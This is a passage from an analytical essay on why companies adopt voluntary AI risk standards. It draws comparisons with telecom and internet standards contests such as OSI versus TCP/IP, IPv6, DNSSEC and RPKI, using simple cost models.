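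Such a buyer would want much of the same information as a safety regulator. According to Yoo, this includes where the training data came from, how recent and accurate they are, and how much of them a computer generated. The buyer also needs to know what range of cases the data cover, because models do much better within that range than outside it. Other relevant information includes the supplier's tests, its defences against attack, and the rate of error it considers acceptable. Yoo concludes that standards designed to let these companies work together should reduce bias and improve safety as a by-product.

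This is the most promising of the arguments, because it puts the incentive inside ordinary sales.

 

This argument works best when a bad product hurts the company that bought it. Yoo mentions Zillow, the American property company, which used an algorithm to find and buy undervalued houses. The housing market changed during the pandemic, so the algorithm's past data became a poor guide, and Zillow ended the programme after losing more than $1 billion. A company facing such losses has a strong reason to ask its supplier under what conditions an algorithm's predictions are likely to fail.

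Yoo argues that nobody in the chain wants to deploy a system that performs poorly. That is true of the performance the customer measures, but an employer may never notice that its hiring tool is biased against women. Removing sex from the data may not help because, as Yoo explains, a model can infer a forbidden trait from other details that correlate with it.

A law can give employers a reason to demand audited tools. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's charitable arm, describes a 2021 New York City law that forbids employers to use automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Developers who want to sell these tools to employers there therefore need an audit. The demand comes from their customers, but it would disappear if the city repealed the law or stopped enforcing it.

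Governments can also create demand by spending their own money. Faveri and colleagues want governments and other large buyers to announce that they will favour certified AI systems. They think certification needs this signal to grow beyond pilot schemes. A public buyer has an advantage over a private one because it can write the interests of third parties into its contracts. But it can influence only companies that want its business, and perhaps only the products it buys.

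A small company that builds on one of a few leading models may lack the bargaining power to get more information than the developer chooses to give. Yoo notes that in December 2025 the developer xAI sued to block a California law that requires disclosures about training data, arguing that the law would take its trade secrets and compel it to speak. A company that sues to avoid disclosing this information is unlikely to give it to a small customer on request, although it might share some in confidence with a large one.

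### Selling into a strict market

When a large market adopts strict rules, companies may follow them elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect, after the EU's influence on products sold worldwide. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the idea to AI in 2022, while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. They distinguished a *de facto* effect, in which companies change what they sell outside the EU, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments copy the EU's rules.

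The *de facto* effect depends on whether offering the strict version everywhere costs a developer less than maintaining a separate, laxer one. Suppose a developer earns so much in the EU that it will comply there regardless, and that offering the strict version everywhere else would cost it another 1 unit, perhaps through slower releases. If building and maintaining a laxer version costs 1.5 units, the developer will sell the strict version everywhere. If it costs only 0.5 units, the developer will sell both, and people outside the EU will get the laxer one.

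For AI, the cost of a second version probably depends on when in development a requirement applies. A chatbot's operator can cheaply apply different filters to users in different countries, but rules about training data may require training a second model. A process standard could also spread beyond the market that requires it, since few companies would want one team that assesses risks for Europe and another that skips the assessment for everyone else. A company could still limit its certificate to a single product or office.

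Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected both effects for parts of the EU's rules, with the *de facto* effect most likely among large American companies whose systems the Act would class as high-risk. Mueller and Yoo caution that a developer can build an AI system to satisfy one jurisdiction without affecting its systems elsewhere, whereas the internet needs worldwide agreement on its core protocols to function. They still expect many companies to prefer a single system, because it is cheaper than tailoring one to each market.

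The *de jure* effect looks weaker than it did in 2022. Yoo reports that in August 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, saw no sign that other countries would follow the AI Act's approach. That December, the Australian government set aside its plan for mandatory guardrails. By then, the EU was considering delaying some of the Act's obligations.

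The Brussels effect is a good argument that a safety standard doesn't need a world government behind it, since one jurisdiction with enough customers may be enough. It is a weaker argument against the need for enforcement, because a company that could ignore the rules in Europe would have no strict version to sell elsewhere.

### Lawsuits, insurance and the threat of regulation

A company can also adopt a standard to protect itself from legal claims. Yoo argues that the company providing the final product bears most of the liability, which gives it a strong incentive to keep badly designed or biased systems off the market. It can then demand better work from its suppliers.

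Suppose a firm that skips the standard has a 5 percent chance of causing an injury for which a court would award 30, and following the standard would remove this risk. The expected loss of 1.5 exceeds the standard's net cost of 1, so the firm follows it. If only one in three injured people can trace the harm to the firm and prove it, the expected loss falls to 0.5 and the firm skips the standard. Harm from AI can be hard to trace, since someone rejected by a hiring tool may never learn that a tool was involved.

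Mueller and Yoo explain that a firm accused of negligence can offer its adherence to a widely accepted standard as evidence that it took reasonable care, though this evidence doesn't settle the case. This possible defence is another reason to adopt a standard, but it could also weaken the incentive to do the work the standard requires. If merely holding a certificate halved the chance of losing in court, the firm in the earlier example could skip the work and see its expected loss fall from 1.5 to 0.75, which is less than the net cost of 1. The protection would then lead the firm to skip work it would otherwise have done.

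The best reply is that courts can look beyond the certificate. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, which may reveal far more than a routine audit. This scrutiny comes after the harm, but a company that expects it has a reason to do the required safety work beforehand.

An insurer could apply some of the same pressure earlier by charging less to companies that follow a standard. Because the insurer pays the claims, it has a financial reason to find out whether certified companies cause less harm. But it needs a record of past claims to do so, and new or very rare kinds of harm don't provide one. It also has no financial reason to care about harm that nobody can make its client pay for.

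Mueller and Yoo put more weight on the threat of regulation. If voluntary standards visibly fail, governments may impose stricter rules, so companies have a reason to make the voluntary ones work. They cite supporting research on corporate environmentalism by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) and advise governments to keep the threat credible by periodically reviewing whether they need to step in.

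However, regulation would fall on careful and careless companies alike. Suppose it would cost each firm 5. In an industry with two or three large firms, one firm's adoption might reduce the chance of regulation by 30 percentage points, which is worth 1.5 to that firm and enough to make it adopt. Among a hundred small firms, one firm's adoption might reduce the chance by one point, worth 0.05, so each would rather leave the effort to the others. The threat of regulation is therefore more likely to motivate the few developers of the most advanced models than the many companies that sell hiring software.

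The threat of government action also has to be credible. By Yoo's own account, governments in the United States, the EU, Britain and Australia are shifting their focus from the harms of AI to growth and productivity. Yoo welcomes this shift, but a company that expects it to last has less to fear from ignoring a voluntary standard. The shift could still reverse, perhaps overnight after a serious accident.

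Mueller and Yoo also consider what happens if companies abandon a demanding standards body for a lenient one. They imagine that campaigners and academics stay behind and write a stricter standard, so that any company choosing the weaker one risks public anger and, eventually, regulation. This works only if outsiders can tell which standard is stricter. Mueller and Yoo themselves complain that ISO/IEC 42001 costs 199 Swiss francs to read and that independent experts have no formal way to take part directly in writing ISO and IEC standards. Few members of the public have seen these documents, so public anger is a weak way to keep them strict.

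### One set of evidence for several regulators

Some proposals try to make adoption cheaper rather than more rewarding. They would make different sets of rules overlap enough that the same evidence could satisfy several regulators. Faveri and colleagues call this "regulatory interoperability".

Faveri and colleagues compare this to the shipping container. Countries have different rules about which side of the road lorries drive on, how fast they may go and what they may carry, but a standard-size container can travel through all of them. AI laws likewise wouldn't have to be identical, only compatible enough for a company to use the same evidence in different countries. They expect small companies to benefit most, since large ones can already afford lawyers and separate systems for each market.

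The machine-readable label that Wasi and colleagues propose is a container of this kind for information about risk. Their example describes a system that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first. It lists the data source (clinical notes from EU hospitals), two measures of bias, the energy used, a warning that nobody has validated the system for children, and the system's classification as high-risk under EU law.

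The label standardises how a company reports a result but leaves each government to decide what result is good enough. One of the bias measures in the example is a disparate impact ratio of 0.87, meaning one group receives favourable decisions 87 percent as often as another. If one country required at least 0.8 and another at least 0.9, the same file would show that the system met only the first country's requirement.

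This flexibility makes the proposal politically feasible but limits how much the proposal can improve safety. Suppose a company sells in four countries and each regulator's paperwork costs it 0.5. A strict standard requires work that costs 3, and a weak one requires work that costs 1.

| | Separate paperwork | Shared paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Strict standard | 5 | 3.5 |
| Weak standard | 3 | 1.5 |

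The shared format saves 1.5 under either standard. That could persuade a company to join a scheme it would otherwise avoid, but the strict standard still costs 2 more than the weak one. The container comparison has the same limitation. A standard container makes it cheaper to ship anything that fits inside, whether or not it is safe.

A shared format could even weaken the Brussels effect. Part of the cost of selling a laxer version abroad is documenting it separately for each regulator, and a common file would reduce that cost. This matters more if paperwork accounts for more of the expense of a second version than engineering does, which probably varies by product.

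Faveri and colleagues provide a cautionary example in INSPIRE, a 2007 EU directive that required member states to share environmental and geographic data in common formats. By 2023 more than 95 percent of the datasets were accessible, but their quality was uneven, and Greece and Italy ran one system for the EU and another for domestic use. The directive got governments to produce data in the required form, but they did not always rely on it themselves. A company could likewise fill in an AI risk label for regulators while its engineers worked from something else.

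Wasi and colleagues anticipate much of this. They distinguish the integrity of a label from its truthfulness. A digital signature proves that nobody has altered the figures since the company signed them, but not that the company tested its system fairly. They propose attaching a digital fingerprint of the test data so that an independent auditor can run the same tests on the same data and compare the results. A company would also have to explain its choice of bias measure, which would make it easier to spot a company that had picked the most flattering one. Auditors could make unannounced checks on the live system, and a company whose results drifted too far from the certified ones would lose its certificate.

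These checks are a better argument for the label than the saving on paperwork. In the certificate example, firms profit from cheating when auditors catch only a quarter of cheats and the only penalty is losing the certificate. If a shared format made tests cheaper to repeat, and auditors caught half of cheats as a result, the threat of losing the same certificate would be enough to keep firms honest. The format would then help a strict standard survive, even though it gave nobody a reason to prefer a strict one.

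How well this works depends on what an auditor can test. Yoo describes an IEEE standard for automated driving that lists 23 attributes an inspector can verify and six that can be observed only in real-world use. Repeating a test also helps little if laboratories disagree about how to measure the result. After the EU defined nanomaterials in 2011, identical materials were classified differently depending on the technique used, and it took a large research project, NanoDefine, to develop methods that laboratories could agree on. Wasi and colleagues accept that the science of testing AI is similarly immature and call for public investment in it so that the labels don't become "compliance theater".

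Someone still has to insist on a good result. Governments provided that backing in the precedents Wasi and colleagues rely on. Companies used ISO/IEC 27001 to help them comply with the EU's data protection law, which carried heavy fines, and the software bill of materials spread after an American executive order. Wasi and colleagues would agree, since they want laws to define acceptable behaviour and standards to specify how companies demonstrate it. Faveri and colleagues are less clear. They propose judging standards bodies by such measures as the number of certificates, the speed of drafting and the savings for small companies, but not by whether AI systems do less harm.

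In response to all these doubts, Mueller and Yoo argue that the regulation on offer is often slow, poorly informed and open to lobbying by the same companies. That is a fair argument against dismissing a certificate because some holders will cheat. But the contrast between voluntary standards and regulation is less clear-cut than this suggests, because several of the incentives Mueller and Yoo describe, including discrimination law, negligence claims and the threat of new rules, come from the state. If a voluntary standard depends on those incentives, weakening them would weaken the standard too.

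## Case histories of compatibility contests in telecom and the internet

The best-known contests over compatibility in telecom and the internet were long and messy, even though adopters gain from using the same standard and should need no court, insurer or regulator to push them into it. Governments across Europe, North America and Asia backed the OSI network standards, which lost to TCP/IP, the product of a research project. Two incompatible kinds of 56k modem split the market until the ITU settled on a third. The internet's engineers defined IPv6, the successor to its basic protocol, in 1996, and it took thirty years to reach half of Google's users.

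### OSI against TCP/IP

In the 1970s, engineers were learning to send data by packet switching, which breaks a message into small packets and reassembles them at the other end. They disagreed about how closely a network should imitate a telephone call. IBM and Europe's telephone monopolies wanted "virtual circuits", which set up a connection before any data moves. A group of researchers preferred datagrams, packets that each travel independently.

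According to IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*, a 2013 history that draws on interviews with participants, a group of researchers chaired by Vint Cerf submitted a datagram protocol to the international committee for telephone standards in 1975. The telecom engineers who dominated the committee rejected the proposal as too risky and untested. Cerf resigned as chair and joined Robert Kahn at ARPA, the US military's research agency, where they directed the development of TCP/IP among a small community of ARPA contractors, outside the international committees.

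Many of Cerf's former colleagues turned to ISO, which set up a committee in 1977 to write standards for Open Systems Interconnection, or OSI. Customers such as General Motors, which had dozens of plants and hundreds of suppliers using largely incompatible machines, had good reasons to want these standards. But the committee was open to anyone with an interest in the outcome, including companies that stood to lose from the standards. John Day, a member of the US delegation, recalled that IBM's representatives expertly exploited the other delegates' quarrels. This fits Katz and Shapiro's model, in which a dominant firm often prefers to stay incompatible. The computer and telecom engineers never resolved their argument over datagrams, so they put both designs into OSI as options, which made it larger and more complicated.

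OSI still looked like the winner for most of the 1980s. In 1985 the US National Research Council advised the Defense Department to move from TCP/IP to OSI, and the department officially agreed. In 1988 the Commerce Department ordered that all computers government agencies bought after August 1990 use OSI.

By then TCP/IP was already running. ARPA had paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems, including a version of Unix from the University of California, Berkeley. On January 1, 1983, the agency stopped supporting the old protocol on its own network, the ARPANET, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. Companies could implement TCP/IP for free, while ISO charged for every paper copy of its standards. In 1989 Brian Carpenter, an OSI supporter, received a standing ovation for a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?", and by the mid-1990s TCP/IP had won.

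The internet engineers' preference for "rough consensus and running code" over top-down procedure, which Faveri and colleagues credit, is only part of the explanation. ARPA's 1983 order to its contractors was one of the most top-down decisions in this history, and it worked because ARPA controlled a network the contractors wanted to stay on. The Commerce Department could make agencies buy OSI equipment, but it couldn't make the people those agencies wanted to reach use it too.

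Noel Chiappa, who took part in these events, makes a similar point in *Fwd* (Chiappa, 2013), a message to a mailing list on internet history. He called the magazine's account pretty accurate but thought it dwelt too much on committees and too little on TCP/IP's head start in users. He invoked Metcalfe's law, under which a network's value grows with the number of possible connections between its users. A network of 1,000 machines has about 500,000 possible pairs, and one of 10,000 machines has about 50 million, so ten times as many machines gives about a hundred times as many pairs. The law exaggerates the value of large networks, since nobody wants to contact everyone, but it explains why a modest lead can be hard to overcome.

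The head start can't be the whole explanation. Until 1992, the managers of the internet's subsidised backbone banned commercial traffic from it. For most of the 1980s, businesses that wanted to connect different makers' computers therefore had reason to wait for OSI, but OSI's committees were too slow to use that opportunity.

### The 56K modem contest

Before broadband, most households connected to the internet with a modem that dialed a provider over the telephone line. In 1997, companies began selling two incompatible technologies that raised the top speed to 56 kilobits per second. US Robotics sold X2, while Rockwell and Lucent backed K56flex. Subscribers got the higher speed only if their provider's equipment used the same technology as their modem. Otherwise, they connected at the older, slower speed.

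*Coordination versus differentiation in a standards war* (Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman, 2006) found that providers tended to differ from their local competitors rather than converge on one technology. A provider was less likely to adopt a technology if more of its competitors had adopted it. Subscribers usually chose a provider with a local number to avoid long-distance charges, so providers competed in many small markets instead of one national one. The study could therefore compare each provider's choice with those of its local competitors.

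Competing internet providers can both gain by installing different modem technologies. Suppose a town has two providers, 1,000 owners of X2 modems and 1,000 owners of K56flex modems. If both providers install X2, they split the X2 owners and get 500 customers with fast connections each. If one installs X2 and the other K56flex, each gets 1,000 such customers and faces less pressure to cut prices. Subscribers want a modem that matches their own provider's equipment, but they have no reason to care what their neighbours use, because everyone reaches the same internet.

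Like any study of market choices, this one has to rule out other explanations. The most obvious one, local conditions, works in the opposite direction. Providers in the same town dealt with the same telephone lines and similar customers, which should have made their choices more alike.

In February 1998 the ITU agreed on a common standard, V.90, and manufacturers adopted it. They had more to gain from agreement than the providers did, since customers who feared buying the wrong modem could put off buying one. A companion study, *Coordination costs and standard setting*, argues that the usual model of a standards war is misleading here, because companies were competing for customers while bargaining over the common standard at the ITU, and sales and negotiations influenced each other.

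The 56K contest is good evidence that firms can need a standards body even when compatibility is clearly useful, but they needed it only to reach agreement. Once V.90 existed, nobody had to inspect modems to stop manufacturers from secretly abandoning it, because a modem that didn't follow the standard would have connected at a lower speed.

### IPv6 and the network that kept working

Every device that communicates directly over the internet needs a numerical address. IPv4, the older version of the Internet Protocol, has room for about 4.3 billion. APNIC, which distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, recounts in *How we measure* (2025) that engineers could see a shortage coming by 1990, when the internet was still tiny but doubling every year. At that rate, one important class of addresses would have run out in 1994. The IETF first changed how it divided the addresses to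 make them last longer, then began looking for a replacement for IPv4.

In 1992 several of the internet community's leaders recommended considering a protocol from OSI for the job. Engineers at a meeting that July protested and removed those leaders. IEEE Spectrum attributes this to prejudice against anything from OSI. Dave Crocker, who was on the IETF's steering group at the time of the protest, disputes that explanation in *Fwd* (Crocker, 2013), another message to the same mailing list. He had thought the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance of winning, and says the engineers objected to a board choosing it before they had finished comparing the candidates. They eventually settled on a design of their own, IPv6, which has vastly more addresses than IPv4.

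A device that uses only IPv6 can't communicate directly with one that uses only IPv4. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) explains that engineers looked for a protocol that would connect the two but found nothing workable. A network that adopted IPv6 therefore had to keep running IPv4 or pay for equipment to translate between them. Network address translation let a whole household, and later thousands of a provider's customers, share a single IPv4 address, so companies that had invested heavily in IPv4 could put off the change and lose very little.

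This is the excess inertia that Farrell and Saloner described. Unlike phone owners who stayed on 3G and lost service when it ended, people who stayed on IPv4 could still reach almost everything, because IPv6 adopters made sure they remained reachable over IPv4.

Adoption has nevertheless been growing for more than a decade. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that 50.10 percent of Google's users reached it over IPv6 on March 28, 2026, the first time the share had passed half. In April, APNIC's estimate was lower, at 42 percent, mainly because APNIC weights each country by its estimated number of internet users, while Google counts the people who visit its services.

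These averages hide large differences between countries. Ford puts adoption at 73 percent in France and 72 percent in India, but 10 percent in Spain and 4 percent in Egypt. Brazil had reached 60 percent by October 28, after two decades of coordinated investment and training, according to Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6*. France and Spain share a border and exchange data constantly, so the gap between them would be hard to explain if IPv6 had a strong network effect of its own.

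Local costs explain more of the pattern of IPv6 adoption. New companies with few IPv4 addresses often found it cheaper to build on IPv6 from the start, as the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio did. IPv4 addresses traded for about $50 each in 2019, according to Tom's Hardware. Since 2024, Amazon has charged its cloud customers half a cent an hour for each address, or about $44 a year, which gives a customer a reason to switch to IPv6 even if nobody else does.

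State plans have also helped spread IPv6, though more with access than with use. Gong (2026), in *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿*, a report for China's state news agency, writes that under a national programme China had reached 869 million active IPv6 users by the end of 2025, or 77 percent of its internet users. But IPv6 carried only about 34 percent of the country's network traffic, and that share had barely risen by June 2026. The share was 71 percent on mobile networks and 32 percent on fixed ones.

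Traffic measurements elsewhere can show an even lower share of IPv6. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, objected that Google's figure mostly reflects people watching YouTube, and pointed to a large exchange in Seattle where IPv6 made up about 10 percent of traffic. The Seattle figure probably understates IPv6's share. As Jordi Palet noted in a comment on APNIC's article, big video companies keep copies of their files inside providers' networks, so much of their IPv6 traffic never crosses an exchange.

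Websites have also adopted IPv6 unevenly. More than half of the website hosts in one survey now offer it, but CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* attributes much of this to a few large hosting and cloud companies. Common Crawl, which archives the web, found support among 71 percent of the top 100 hosts but only 32 percent of those ranked between 50,001 and 100,000. GitHub, Reddit and TikTok were among the large sites without it. When a hosting company turns IPv6 on by default, thousands of its customers adopt it without having to make a decision, which is much easier than persuading them one at a time.

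*The Diffusion of Networking Technologies* (Goldberg and Liu, 2018) uses a mathematical model to study whether a government could speed up such a transition by choosing the right early adopters. The model covers upgrades that work only along an unbroken path of networks that have them. Each network has a threshold and upgrades once doing so would make it part of a connected group of at least that many upgraded networks, including itself.

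Suppose five networks, A to E, are connected in a row, and each will upgrade only if that puts it in a connected group of at least three upgraded networks. If a government pays A and E to upgrade, no others follow, because B and D would each be in a group of only two and C would be alone. If it pays A and B instead, C upgrades because it completes a group of three, and D and E follow. The subsidy costs the same in both cases, but it works only when the early adopters are close enough together for one more network to complete a group of three. Finding the smallest set of early adopters that leads all the others to upgrade is hard when there are many networks, so Goldberg and Liu designed a method that finds a set whose size is within a guaranteed factor of the smallest.

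IPv6 fits this model only loosely because adopters also run IPv4 and can use translators where part of a path lacks IPv6. They don't have to wait for a path that supports IPv6 from end to end, but they also gain less when one becomes available.

### Power, preparation and the division of gains

These contests left some participants much better off than others. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in 1991 that such differences are the main problem in global communications. States usually agree that a common arrangement would be better than none but disagree about which to choose. He describes them as choosing a point on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing. In the earlier connector game, this frontier includes both firms choosing A and both choosing B, and each of these outcomes favours a different firm.

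Krasner argues that power decides between the two. He compared four areas of communications. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites), power was unequal and states disagreed on basic principles, so they formed no common regime. A country with a satellite, for example, can photograph another without its consent. But no state could allocate radio frequencies or run international telecommunications alone, because signals interfere across borders and a call abroad needs a foreign network to complete it. In these two areas states did agree on rules, which changed as the balance of power changed.

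Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, also begin with a coordination game in which each side prefers a different standard, but they emphasise preparation over power. They studied ISO and the IEC, where a company exerts influence mostly through its national standards body and so has an advantage if that body's organisation fits the international one. Companies without this advantage tend to get involved only after others have shaped the draft. In contrast to Krasner, Büthe and Mattli argue in *The New Global Rulers* that influence depends on providing timely information and speaking with a single voice, not on a state's economic power.

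*Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) mainly compares Europe with the United States. European countries typically have one dominant standards body each, and these bodies coordinate with one another, while the American system is more fragmented. In a survey of companies in five countries in 2001 and 2002, 87 percent of American respondents and 95 percent of European ones expected more standards to come from the international level. The vast majority of Europeans also thought this desirable, but the Americans were almost evenly split.

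We would expect this survey result if European companies were better placed to win in ISO and the IEC. It is not conclusive, because American companies also had a huge home market and may have felt less need for international standards. A survey of opinions also can't show whose proposals ended up in the text.

The contest between OSI and TCP/IP doesn't fit either account well. The United States was the leading power in computing and an American design won, but the US government had officially backed OSI. OSI's supporters organised early and followed ISO's procedures, but users chose TCP/IP. The two accounts are better at explaining who gains from an agreement than whether people will use it. Both also assume that agreement benefits everyone, so neither helps much in explaining a participant who agrees to a standard and then quietly ignores it.

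### Four lessons and what they depend on

People who draw advice from these contests usually recommend taking part early, choosing the right forum, shipping a working implementation and building an installed base of users.

Taking part early helps a company influence a standard's text, even without a network effect. Büthe and Mattli, in *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, find that the procedures of ISO and the IEC reward early involvement, and those procedures apply to safety standards too. A company that gets its design into a compatibility standard profits because everyone else then needs that design. Influence over a safety standard matters little if companies can ignore the standard, but much more if governments use it in law. World Trade Organization rules make legal use more likely, because they oblige members to base technical regulations on international standards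 whenever possible. An early participant could also use its influence to weaken the standard.

Cerf benefited from choosing his forum. After the telephone committee rejected his group's protocol, he joined Kahn at ARPA, where they developed TCP/IP with a smaller community. Many companies have since taken their own standards to smaller groups. Winn (2009), in *Globalization and Standards*, cites a European survey of 240 industry groups writing information technology standards, more than 90 percent of them with American roots. She explains that these groups are often faster than the formal bodies, partly because they are less transparent and focus narrowly on economic questions.

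A small group can start without everyone's agreement if outsiders will later want to connect, so this version of the lesson depends on adopters gaining from agreement. When a standard imposes costs on adopters for the benefit of others, the freedom to start without everyone's agreement can be harmful. Winn points out that a standard may be ready sooner and cheaper to adopt if it lets companies push social costs onto other people. Campaigners for a strict safety standard may therefore want to limit companies' choice of forum.

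A working implementation makes a standard easier to adopt, as Berkeley's Unix did for TCP/IP. This benefit doesn't need a network effect, so it could help a safety standard too. In the safety game, free tools that cut the cost of adoption from 3 to 1.5 would make adoption worthwhile whatever the rival did. Running code also showed that a protocol worked, because anyone could see one machine connect to another, but this second benefit does need a network effect. A free risk assessment template offers no such proof, and a company could fill it in carelessly.

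The advice to build an installed base depends most on adopters gaining from agreement. Each new user of TCP/IP gave the next one a reason to join, but in the safety game earlier adopters give later ones no reason to join. Earlier adopters would matter in an assurance game, or if so many suppliers had a certificate that buyers began to demand it. Even for compatibility standards, an installed base can help one standard and hinder its successor, as IPv4's installed base was the main obstacle to IPv6.

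### Why famous contests are a poor sample

Historians and economists tend to study dramatic contests with a recognisable winner, so it is risky to infer rules for success from their cases. Early working code in eight of ten celebrated standards would mean little if eight of ten failed standards had it too, and few people keep records of the failures. Even OSI, which had thousands of engineers and policymakers behind it, is now largely forgotten outside a small circle of veterans. In the 56K contest, both sides shipped working products and neither won outright.

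A single case also combines causes that are hard to separate. TCP/IP had free code, public money, a small group of designers, a firm deadline and a head start in users. We can't tell from its victory which of these was necessary, or whether OSI would have won if ISO had given its documents away.

The cases are also too alike in the respect that matters most here, because people adopted all of these technologies to connect with others. IPv6 shows that compatibility isn't enough for quick agreement, but none of the cases can show how well early participation or free code would work for a standard that didn't help people connect.

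Larger collections of ordinary standards would help with some of these problems. *The Politics of International Standardization*, a dissertation on ISO, includes a new database of ISO's standardisation process and finds that political, economic and strategic factors all drive the process. Such a database can include the many standards that nobody fought over in public. It can't include proposals that never reached ISO, and a record of how a committee wrote a standard doesn't show whether companies followed it.

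## Measurements of security standards in internet and telephone networks

Telecom engineers have also written standards that stop criminals from impersonating a website, diverting internet traffic or faking the number a call comes from. A network that ignores these standards keeps working, and much of the harm falls on people who use other networks. These standards are therefore a closer comparison for AI risk management than Wi-Fi or TCP/IP. They are also fairly easy to study, because researchers can often count the adopters without access to their networks.

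### Critical mass and how to reach it

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) models why people may fail to adopt a security protocol that would benefit them all. In the simplest version, each user who adopts bears a cost c and gets a benefit B(x), which rises with the share of users who have adopted, x, because secure messages are more useful when more people can send them. Users adopt once B(x) is greater than c, and they lose nothing by waiting until then. The share at which B(x) equals c is the critical mass. Nobody wants to adopt until the share passes that point, after which everybody does, as in an assurance game with many players.

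Ozment and Schechter write the benefit as

B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), with Q = e^M − 1,

where M is the benefit to each user when everyone has adopted. The curve is steep at first and then flattens, because the first people you can reach securely matter more than the last. Suppose M is 3. If adoption costs 2, the critical mass is (e² − 1)/(e³ − 1), or about 33 percent of users. Halving the cost to 1 lowers it to 9 percent. Under Metcalfe's law, where every extra user adds the same benefit, the two figures would be 67 and 33 percent.

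Protocols that prove who sent a message face an extra obstacle to adoption. Suppose Bob's email program can check signatures, and he receives an unsigned message that appears to come from Alice. The message is a forgery if Alice signs all her mail, but it may be genuine if she has never adopted signing, and Bob usually can't tell whether she has. If he accepts unsigned mail, he is open to forgeries, but if he rejects it, he loses mail from everyone who hasn't adopted signing. In the example where adoption costs 1, suppose that rejecting unsigned mail costs Bob another 2 when nobody signs, and proportionately less as more people do. The critical mass then rises from 9 percent to about 41 percent.

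Ozment and Schechter list six ways to get a protocol past this point:

- A global mandate fines everyone who doesn't adopt.
- A partial mandate covers only enough users to reach critical mass, such as government agencies and their suppliers.
- Bundling adds a second technology that benefits even the earliest adopters.
- A large organisation can adopt internally, as companies did when they bought fax machines to connect their own offices.
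- A group of likely adopters can agree to join together.
- A subsidy lowers the cost, through a tax break or free software, for example.

A temporary subsidy or mandate is enough if every user gains once the protocol is widespread. But for some users, whom Ozment and Schechter call losers, the cost of adopting may exceed their own benefit even though society gains. If M is 3, a user who faces a cost of 4 will never adopt voluntarily. The winners could compensate the losers, but the gains are usually spread over too many people to collect. Losers therefore need a lasting subsidy or mandate. An AI developer that bears little of the harm it causes may be a loser in this sense.

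### DNSSEC and signed names

To open a website, a browser looks up the numerical address for the site's name in the domain name system, a directory spread across many servers. An attacker on the network path, such as someone running a fake wireless hotspot, can forge the reply and send the visitor to a different server. Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC) prevent this with signatures. The operator of the directory's root signs the key for .com, the operator of .com signs the key for example.com, and the owner of example.com signs its own records. The resolver, a server that looks up names on the user's behalf, can check this chain of signatures and discard a forged reply.

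Under DNSSEC, the owner of a domain name, or a company it hires, pays to manage the keys, and whoever runs the resolver, usually an internet provider, pays to check the signatures. Visitors benefit most, though they have usually never heard of DNSSEC. It protects them only if the owner has signed the name and their resolver checks the signature.

Ozment and Schechter expected DNSSEC to spread widely through bundled technologies, subsidised software and a mandate for US agencies, though they didn't know how quickly. Twenty years later, APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) put signature checking at 36 percent in 2025 and secure delegation, where the chain of signatures reaches the domain name, at 7 percent. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports delegation records for 203,395 of 3.9 million popular domains, or about 5 percent, but notes that its counts can't be fully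 reconciled.

The share of lookups that DNSSEC protects is smaller still, because the domain must be signed and the resolver must check the signature. According to TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), which analyses data from the network company Cloudflare, 9.9 percent of lookups in the third quarter of 2026 went to signed domains, but resolvers validated only 0.57 percent from end to end. Adoption is still growing slowly. Verisign (2026), which runs .com, reported a rise of 795,410 delegation records between early October 2025 and the end of February 2026. But some internet providers that once checked signatures have stopped, which we wouldn't expect if checking became steadily more attractive as more names were signed.

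### RPKI and the difference between publishing and checking

The internet consists of many thousands of networks, which announce to each other which blocks of addresses they can deliver traffic to. The protocol they use for this, BGP, doesn't verify the announcements, so a network can announce somebody else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, and attract traffic meant for them. RPKI, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure, lets the holder of a block publish a signed claim that names the network allowed to announce it. Other networks can compare announcements with these claims and reject any that conflict.

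Publishing a claim takes little effort and protects the publisher's own addresses wherever other networks check. *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (Müller-Brus, Bruder and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 60 percent of address blocks have a published claim. The five regional registries that hand out internet addresses can sign and host claims for address holders, and their servers distributed 91 percent of the authorisations counted in the paper.

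Checking benefits a network less directly. It keeps the network's own customers from reaching an impostor, but it also protects whoever holds the addresses, who may be on the other side of the world. The network has to run extra software and risks losing contact with genuine destinations, because many conflicts result from faulty claims or legitimate practices rather than attacks. Networks don't have to disclose whether they check, so adoption of checking is harder to count. Müller-Brus and colleagues report only that thousands of networks use the claims and that checking is increasing.

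*Beyond the Next Hop* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured where traffic went by tracing 169.5 million paths from 1,811 networks between April and July 2026. The traces were aimed at 2,764 blocks of IPv6 addresses, each with at least one announcement that conflicted with a published claim. Where an announcement without a conflict was also available, fewer than 10 percent of the traces showed traffic going only towards the conflicting one. Where there was no alternative, about a quarter did. Some of this difference would arise even if no network checked announcements, since a network with two routes may happen to prefer the one without a conflict. But the difference also fits Bob's problem with unsigned mail, because a network that rejects its only route to a destination can no longer reach it.

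Another of their findings supports this. When no alternative existed, blocks whose conflict had an identifiable operational explanation remained reachable from many more networks than blocks whose conflict had none. Operators may therefore tolerate a conflict when they believe the destination is genuine.

A network that checks routes can reject a false one and still hand the traffic to a neighbour that accepted it. The traffic may then end up in the wrong place anyway, which makes checking less worthwhile. Tian and colleagues found a case of such collateral damage from partial checking. A small network can also benefit without checking if the larger provider that carries its traffic checks on its behalf, which gives it more reason to leave checking to others.

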